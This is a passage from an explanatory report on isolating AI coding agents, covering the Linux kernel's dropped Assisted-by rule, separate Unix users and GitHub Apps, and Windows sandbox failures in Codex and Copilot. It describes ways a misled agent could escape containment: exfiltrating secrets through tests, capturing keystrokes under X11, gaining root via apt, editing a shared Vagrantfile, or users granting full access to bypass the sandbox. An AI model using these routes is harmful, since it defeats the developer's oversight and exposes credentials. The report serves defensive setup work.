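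### The end of the kernel's Assisted-by rule

For most of 2026, kernel contributors also had to disclose an agent's help with an `Assisted-by` trailer. The requirement came out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025 and, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), took effect with Linux 7.0. At first, the trailer had to include the tool's name and the model version, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`.

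Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the model. The project could find the commits a model had affected if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if the model turned out to favour a certain kind of security flaw. He wouldn't predict whether the record would ever prove useful for either purpose. In July 2026, Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) shortened the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`, on the grounds that model names gave software companies free advertising and gave maintainers almost no information.

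Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the line because many people ignored it and nobody had explained what the data was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in a mailing-list thread about Layton's patch. He wanted to know when someone was using a model "so that I can review it as-such", and he already found the line useful.

Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 maintainers, meeting in Prague on 8 October, agreed to drop the `Assisted-by` requirement, as Layton's side had wanted. Of 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, 1,884 (about 10%) carried the line, while one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either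 enforce the rule or drop it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reported in mid-October that Kroah-Hartman had also come to support removing it. The change to the documentation was still a proposal then. By early November, the documentation no longer mentioned `Assisted-by`, but the ban on sign-offs by agents remained.

Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued for replacing it with another disclosure rule. He wrote that a policy is a useful way to let people know what the project expects, even if some of them cheat. He also feared that contributors would now resist maintainers' questions about AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that he expected people to understand what they submitted, whatever tools they had used.

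Pinchart has a point about unenforceable rules, because the kernel still depends on one. Maintainers can't verify that a person has reviewed the code she signs off, just as they couldn't tell whether an `Assisted-by` line had been wrongly left out. But a false sign-off still identifies someone who has accepted responsibility, whereas a missing disclosure gave maintainers no information.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and people at the meeting suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. Torvalds gave such an explanation that same week in the description of an experimental series found in his repository on 11 October. He wrote that Claude Code had produced the code, test programs, review and first draft of the text under his direction.

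## What extra work do separate users and accounts cause?

A separate user and a bot account add a few short steps to each task. Most of the extra work comes earlier, when the developer sets up a second working environment, or later, when a tool turns out to have been designed for a single user. The evidence comes from developers' descriptions of their own setups and from complaints on support forums. The developers describe what annoyed them but did not time it, so these sources can't show how many hours the separation adds.

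### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a customer tells Dana that her program miscalculates invoices that include a credit note, and attaches a spreadsheet. Dana already has the `agent` user, the shared folder `/srv/invoices` and a GitHub App. A timer running under her own user gives the agent fresh tokens.

| Step | If the agent runs as Dana | With the separate user and the App |
|---|---|---|
| Start the agent | Run `claude` in the project folder | Switch to `agent`, change to the project folder, then run `claude` |
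| Show it the spreadsheet | Give the path in Downloads | Copy the file to a folder that `agent` can read |
| Run the tests | Use Dana's tools and test database | Use the agent's own, which Dana set up earlier |
| Correct a line by hand | Edit the file | Edit the file, perhaps after repairing its permissions |
| Commit and push | Use Dana's name and login | Use the bot's name and a token that has not expired |
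| Open the pull request | The agent runs `gh pr create` | Dana opens it, so that GitHub won't let her approve it |

Dana can reduce the first step to one word with an alias:

```
alias invoice-agent="sudo -u agent -i bash -lc 'cd /srv/invoices && claude'"
```

Copying files to the agent is harder to automate, because the closed home folder is meant to keep the agent out of Downloads. The need may be rare, since the developer at Illuminated Computing made a folder for passing files to his agent outside git and has hardly used it. If Dana works alone, the agent can open the pull request itself, which removes another step.

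### Second copies of tools and logins

Software installed for the whole machine, such as git from Debian's package repository, works for both users. But many developers have programming languages installed in their home folders, because version managers such as nvm (for Node.js) and pyenv (for Python) put them there. `agent` can't open Dana's home folder, so it needs its own copies and its own cache of downloaded packages. These take up disk space, and the two users can end up with different language versions, so that a test passes for the agent and fails for Dana. A file in the repository that specifies the version, such as `.nvmrc`, prevents most of these differences.

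Separate package caches for Dana and the agent are worth the extra disk space. If both users could write to one cache, the agent might replace a package that Dana later installs under her own account.

When the agent needs a new system library, Dana has to install it. A `sudo` rule that lets `agent` run only `apt install` could still give it root access, because packages can run scripts as root during installation and the agent could build its own package.

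The agent program also needs updates. Claude Code checks for a new version when it starts, but if the developer installed it under their own account, the agent's user doesn't have permission to replace it. The launch script in *Running Claude Code as yourself* therefore runs `claude update` as the developer first. Installing a second copy in the agent's home folder is simpler, as long as the developer never runs that copy.

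The agent's user also needs its own login to the model provider. On a Mac, Claude Code keeps this login in the keychain, which stays locked when a script starts the agent with `sudo`. *Running Claude Code as yourself* describes a fix in which the developer's keychain stores the password for the agent's keychain. The launch script reads that password and uses it to unlock the agent's keychain. The agent gets no access to the developer's keychain, so this doesn't weaken the separation. The developer calls the full setup "quite a lot of work" and has published scripts that automate it on a Mac.

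### Shared files and installed packages

ApostropheCMS's *How to be more productive with Claude Code, part 1* describes a small home server with two accounts, `human` and `ai`, that can both edit a project in a shared folder. Only `human` has GitHub credentials. The author, who uses the agent for projects his team has no time for, reviews its changes from the `human` account, then commits and pushes them.

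He reports that npm "sometimes makes strange permissions choices" when installing packages, and recommends resetting the files' owner and group afterwards. (The post gives the command as `chmod`, but changing ownership requires `chown`.) A developer in a hurry may instead run `chmod -R 777`, which stops the errors but lets every user and service on the machine change the code.

A more serious problem is that he runs `npm install` as `human`, so the scripts that packages run during installation have his permissions and could take his GitHub login, as the Nx script did. The post warns that a malicious package could mislead Claude Code into sending out source code, but it overlooks the install scripts when it says that his other secrets are safe because `ai` can't read them. Installing packages as `ai` would avoid this problem, though he would then probably have to repair permissions more often.

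Separate clones avoid the ownership problems. *Running Claude Code as yourself* rejects them because its developer finds it quicker to edit the same files as the agent than to exchange commits with it. With clones, Dana would also have to write a second `.env` file with test settings, because git ignores hers, but she would do that only once, and the agent shouldn't have her real settings anyway.

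### Databases, servers and Docker

A separate test database means loading the sample data and making every structural change twice, though a script in the repository can do both. ApostropheCMS suggests leaving a database without a password if it serves only the agent's work and accepts only local connections. Dana's own databases on her laptop would still need passwords.

Two copies of the invoice program can't listen on the same network port. If the agent leaves a test server running on port 3000, Dana's server won't start. The usual command for finding the cause, `lsof -i :3000`, may show nothing unless she runs it with `sudo`, because the process belongs to another user. Giving the agent's copy a different port prevents the conflict.

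Docker was the biggest annoyance for the developer at Illuminated Computing. He would not add the agent to the `docker` group or give it `sudo` rights, since either would undo the separation. He had read about rootless Docker but had not tried it, and was considering giving the agent one of his spare computers instead.

Rootless Docker keeps the separation but adds work. It stores its own copies of images and by default can't use ports below 1024. Its background service needs a full login session, which `sudo -u agent -i` doesn't always create, so Dana may need to log in to the agent's account over SSH to start the service.

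### Editors, windows and phones

If Dana installs an agent as an extension in her usual editor, it still runs under her account. If she connects a VS Code window to `agent@localhost` over SSH, extensions on the remote side run as `agent`, but the others still run as her. ApostropheCMS instead connects VS Code to the `human` account and keeps the agent in its own terminal.

Connecting the editor to the agent's account may also give the agent Dana's GitHub login, as VS Code's credential helper did with OpenClaw. To check, she can run `git ls-remote` in the connected window's terminal, with the HTTPS address of a private repository that the bot can't reach. The command should fail if the agent doesn't have her login.

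Programs with windows are harder to run safely under a separate user. On Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system, Dana can let the agent's programs appear on her screen with `xhost +si:localuser:agent`. But X11 programs can record each other's keystrokes, so the agent could capture her password when she types it for `sudo`. A browser without a visible window is enough for most web testing, and other programs can run on a virtual display under the agent's own user.

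For iPhone apps, SandVault runs Apple's simulator on the developer's side and restricts the agent's requests. An app for a real iPhone needs a signing key, which normally sits in the developer's keychain. Dana should sign those builds herself rather than copy the key. Android's `adb` tool controls phones and emulators through a background server that accepts connections from any user on the computer. The agent may therefore be able to control a phone that Dana has connected. A test phone with no personal data is the safest choice.

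### Reported failures on Windows

The best-documented side effects on Windows come from Microsoft's agent accounts, which run office tasks through Copilot Actions. Microsoft lists three known issues in the preview:

- Windows won't sleep while Copilot has an active conversation.
- When the user shuts down, Windows may warn that someone else is still using the PC.
- On some company computers, profile folders for the agent accounts remain after the work has finished.

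Closing the conversation or quitting Copilot solves the first two. In December 2025, Microsoft was still working on a fix for the third.

According to Pureinfotech's *What is the CodexSandboxUser account on Windows 11?*, Codex's sandbox users appear in the Windows settings and can remain after Codex is uninstalled. If someone deletes them while Codex is still installed, Codex may create them again. The article suggests that OpenAI explain the accounts during setup, because people who find them may suspect malware.

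A GitHub user reported about 170 leftover temporary profile folders on one Windows 11 computer and suspected that repeated failed logins were the cause. *OpenAI Details Codex Windows Sandbox Redesign With Two Local Accounts* (Machine Herald, 2026), a machine-written news article, repeats this single report without testing it.

Setup failures are worse than clutter because they can stop the agent from working. Codex refreshes its sandbox setup before it runs a command, so if the refresh fails, even a command that only lists files doesn't start. A forum user reports this failure on Codex 0.135.0 in *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails with os error 740*. Windows required administrator rights for the refresh, which should not need them. The `unelevated` fallback also failed on the same computer, with a different error.

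This failure has the strongest evidence because OpenAI's own repository records the bug. Windows may treat a program with "setup" in its name as an installer and require administrator rights, unless the file contains a manifest that specifies otherwise. According to the forum report *Codex Desktop for Windows*, OpenAI's developers merged a change affecting the program's build on 20 May 2026 and restored its manifest on 3 June. Forum users said versions 0.137.0 and later worked.

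*Codex Desktop for Windows* mainly describes a different failure, on 6 August. Windows would not start the setup program from the Microsoft Store version of Codex, although an identical copy in the user's own folder worked. Setting `CODEX_CLI_PATH` to the copy of Codex in that folder solved the problem. The report covers only one computer, and Codex itself wrote it from a diagnostic session, so its explanation needs independent confirmation. One reassuring detail in the report is that Codex did not run the blocked commands outside the sandbox.

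Other complaints are harder to interpret:

- In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable*, one user found that both sandbox users existed but normal commands still failed, even after a reinstallation.
- Two people in *Codex is useless, keeps asking to set up Agent sandbox* reported trouble after an update. One said that Codex kept asking to set up the sandbox, and neither found the cause.
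- *Codex tip* recommends installing PowerShell from Microsoft's MSI installer instead of the Store to avoid some "access denied" errors. This is one user's advice.

Tests can also fail after setup has succeeded. In *Windows permissions issue*, a developer's Python tests worked when he ran them himself but failed or hung under Codex when they tried to write temporary files. Using folders inside the project or in his own profile didn't help. A second user, who had seen a similar error, suggested turning off or moving the cache of pytest, the testing tool, but that may not help with files that the tests themselves create. The second user also sometimes gave Codex full access for the session, which lets the tests run by removing the sandbox.

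These threads show that developers should allow time for trouble with the Windows sandbox after updates. They can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people whose setup works rarely write to a support forum. Before switching to full access, a developer can look for the cause of a failure in `sandbox.log`, in the `.sandbox` folder of Codex's settings. OpenAI warns users not to send the neighbouring `.sandbox-secrets` folder with a support request.

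### Tokens and permission to install the App

The one-hour token causes trouble mainly in long sessions. If Dana puts it in an environment variable when the session starts, an agent that works for two hours will fail when it tries to push. She can instead have git read the token file at each push, by running this command as `agent`:

```
git config --global credential.helper \
  '!f() { echo username=x-access-token; echo "password=$(cat ~/.github-token)"; }; f'
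```

The `gh` tool also needs the current token each time, for example with `GH_TOKEN=$(cat ~/.github-token) gh pr view`. If the laptop has been asleep for more than an hour, the push still fails until Dana's timer has run again. A long-lived token would avoid this, but a thief could use it for longer.

In a company, getting the App installed may take longer than creating it. GitHub lets an organization's owners reserve App installations for themselves. A repository administrator then has to send them a request, and can't add a repository to an App the organization already uses. If the owners have also turned off requests, the administrator has to ask them in person or by email. GitHub says members can send a request only from the App's own installation page, not from GitHub Marketplace.

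Replacing a machine user with an App also means checking the team's automation. Many workflows skip changes made by the team's bot so that they don't trigger themselves in an endless loop. They identify the bot by name, so a rule that skips `dana-bot` won't match `dana-agent[bot]`, and the workflow may start looping.

### Workflows that wait and reviews that cost money

Copilot cloud agent adds another delay. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so when Copilot opens a pull request or pushes a change, the repository's workflows wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". Those workflows often run the tests, so if Copilot pushes a fix while Dana is at lunch, the team may not find out whether it works until she comes back.

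GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* describes a setting, added in March 2026, that lets repository administrators skip this approval. The setting is off by default because workflows may have access to tokens and other secrets. The tests run code that Copilot has just written, so a misled agent could write a test that sends those secrets out. Skipping approval is reasonable if the workflows Copilot can trigger have no secrets and can't change the repository. A team could keep its deployment credentials in a separate workflow that runs only after a merge.

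This rule applies to Copilot. Dana's own App has write access to the repository, and its pushes normally start workflows immediately. That saves time, but she has to consider the same risk without being prompted.

If a repository requests a Copilot code review for every pull request, GitHub normally charges the author's Copilot licence, but a bot has no licence. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can review bots' pull requests if an administrator enables a policy for members without a licence, which bills the organization directly. GitHub introduced that policy for human contributors in December 2025 (*Copilot code review now available for organization members without a license*, 2025).

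Since 1 June 2026, Copilot reviews of private repositories have also used GitHub Actions minutes, the time GitHub charges for running automated jobs. GitHub (2026) confirmed that this includes reviews billed directly to an organization, while public repositories still get the minutes free. An agent that opens twenty small pull requests a day could therefore run up a noticeable bill, which the company can limit by setting a budget. If Dana opens the agent's pull requests herself, GitHub should charge the reviews to her licence as usual.

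### The effort compared with other kinds of isolation

| | Solo developer | Team | Managed company laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user | Create the user, then install tools and logins again | Repeat this on every laptop, or maintain a script | IT has to create the user |
| Built-in sandbox | Little or no setup on a Mac or Linux, an administrator prompt on Windows | Agree on common settings | Often works on a Mac, may need IT on Windows |
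| Container | Write a configuration and fix file ownership | Keep one configuration in the repository | IT has to allow the container software |
| Virtual machine | Install a second system and move the project into it | Maintain one image for everyone | IT has to allow it or provide a remote machine |

A built-in sandbox is the least work for a solo developer. According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox works on a Mac without setup, while Linux users should first install bubblewrap, which takes one command. ApostropheCMS rejected Claude Code's sandbox because it let the agent read every folder the user had not excluded, as well as secrets in environment variables. A separate user takes longer to set up but starts with access to much less.

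Containers can also cause file-ownership problems. On Linux, files from the developer's machine keep their numeric user and group IDs inside the container, so the container's user needs a matching ID to edit the project, according to Visual Studio Code's *Add a non-root user to a container*. Centmin Mod's *Claude Code Dev Containers* notes that sharing files with a container can be slow on a Mac or Windows, and that two programs can still need the same port. It also lists a case where Codex's sandbox fails inside Docker because the kernel lacks a feature the sandbox needs.

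A virtual machine avoids most ownership conflicts if the project stays inside it, but Dana then has a second operating system to update. Sharing the project folder between the host and the virtual machine avoids copying but creates a security risk. The developer at Illuminated Computing gives the example of Vagrant, which sets up virtual machines from a file called `Vagrantfile`. Vagrant shares the folder containing that file with the virtual machine by default, so an agent inside could add code to the file that runs on the host the next time the developer uses Vagrant. He prefers the separate user partly because some of the agent's tasks involve running virtual machines, and he doesn't want to run one inside another.

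Any of these setups can also save time. An agent under the developer's own account may ask for permission every few minutes, and the chief executive set up the `ai` account mainly to avoid these requests. joshtronic also lets his agents work with fewer interruptions now that they run as another user. Someone who gives an agent several long tasks a day could recover an afternoon of setup time within weeks, but someone who uses an agent twice a month and reads each command anyway probably won't.

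A team has more reason to choose containers, because one person can fix a problem in the shared configuration for everyone. With separate users, each developer has to keep a second set of tools working on her own laptop. Bot accounts take less work per person as a team grows, because the team can register one App and run one token issuer for everybody.

On a managed laptop, a developer may not have the administrator rights she needs to create a Unix user, and company policy may block the Windows sandbox's users or firewall rules. If IT won't help, a cloud session is probably the easiest way to keep the agent away from her files, although the company still has to approve the service's access to the code. ApostropheCMS, however, decided against Claude Code's cloud version because its software needs a database, and the service's network limits made it impractical to connect to one hosted elsewhere.
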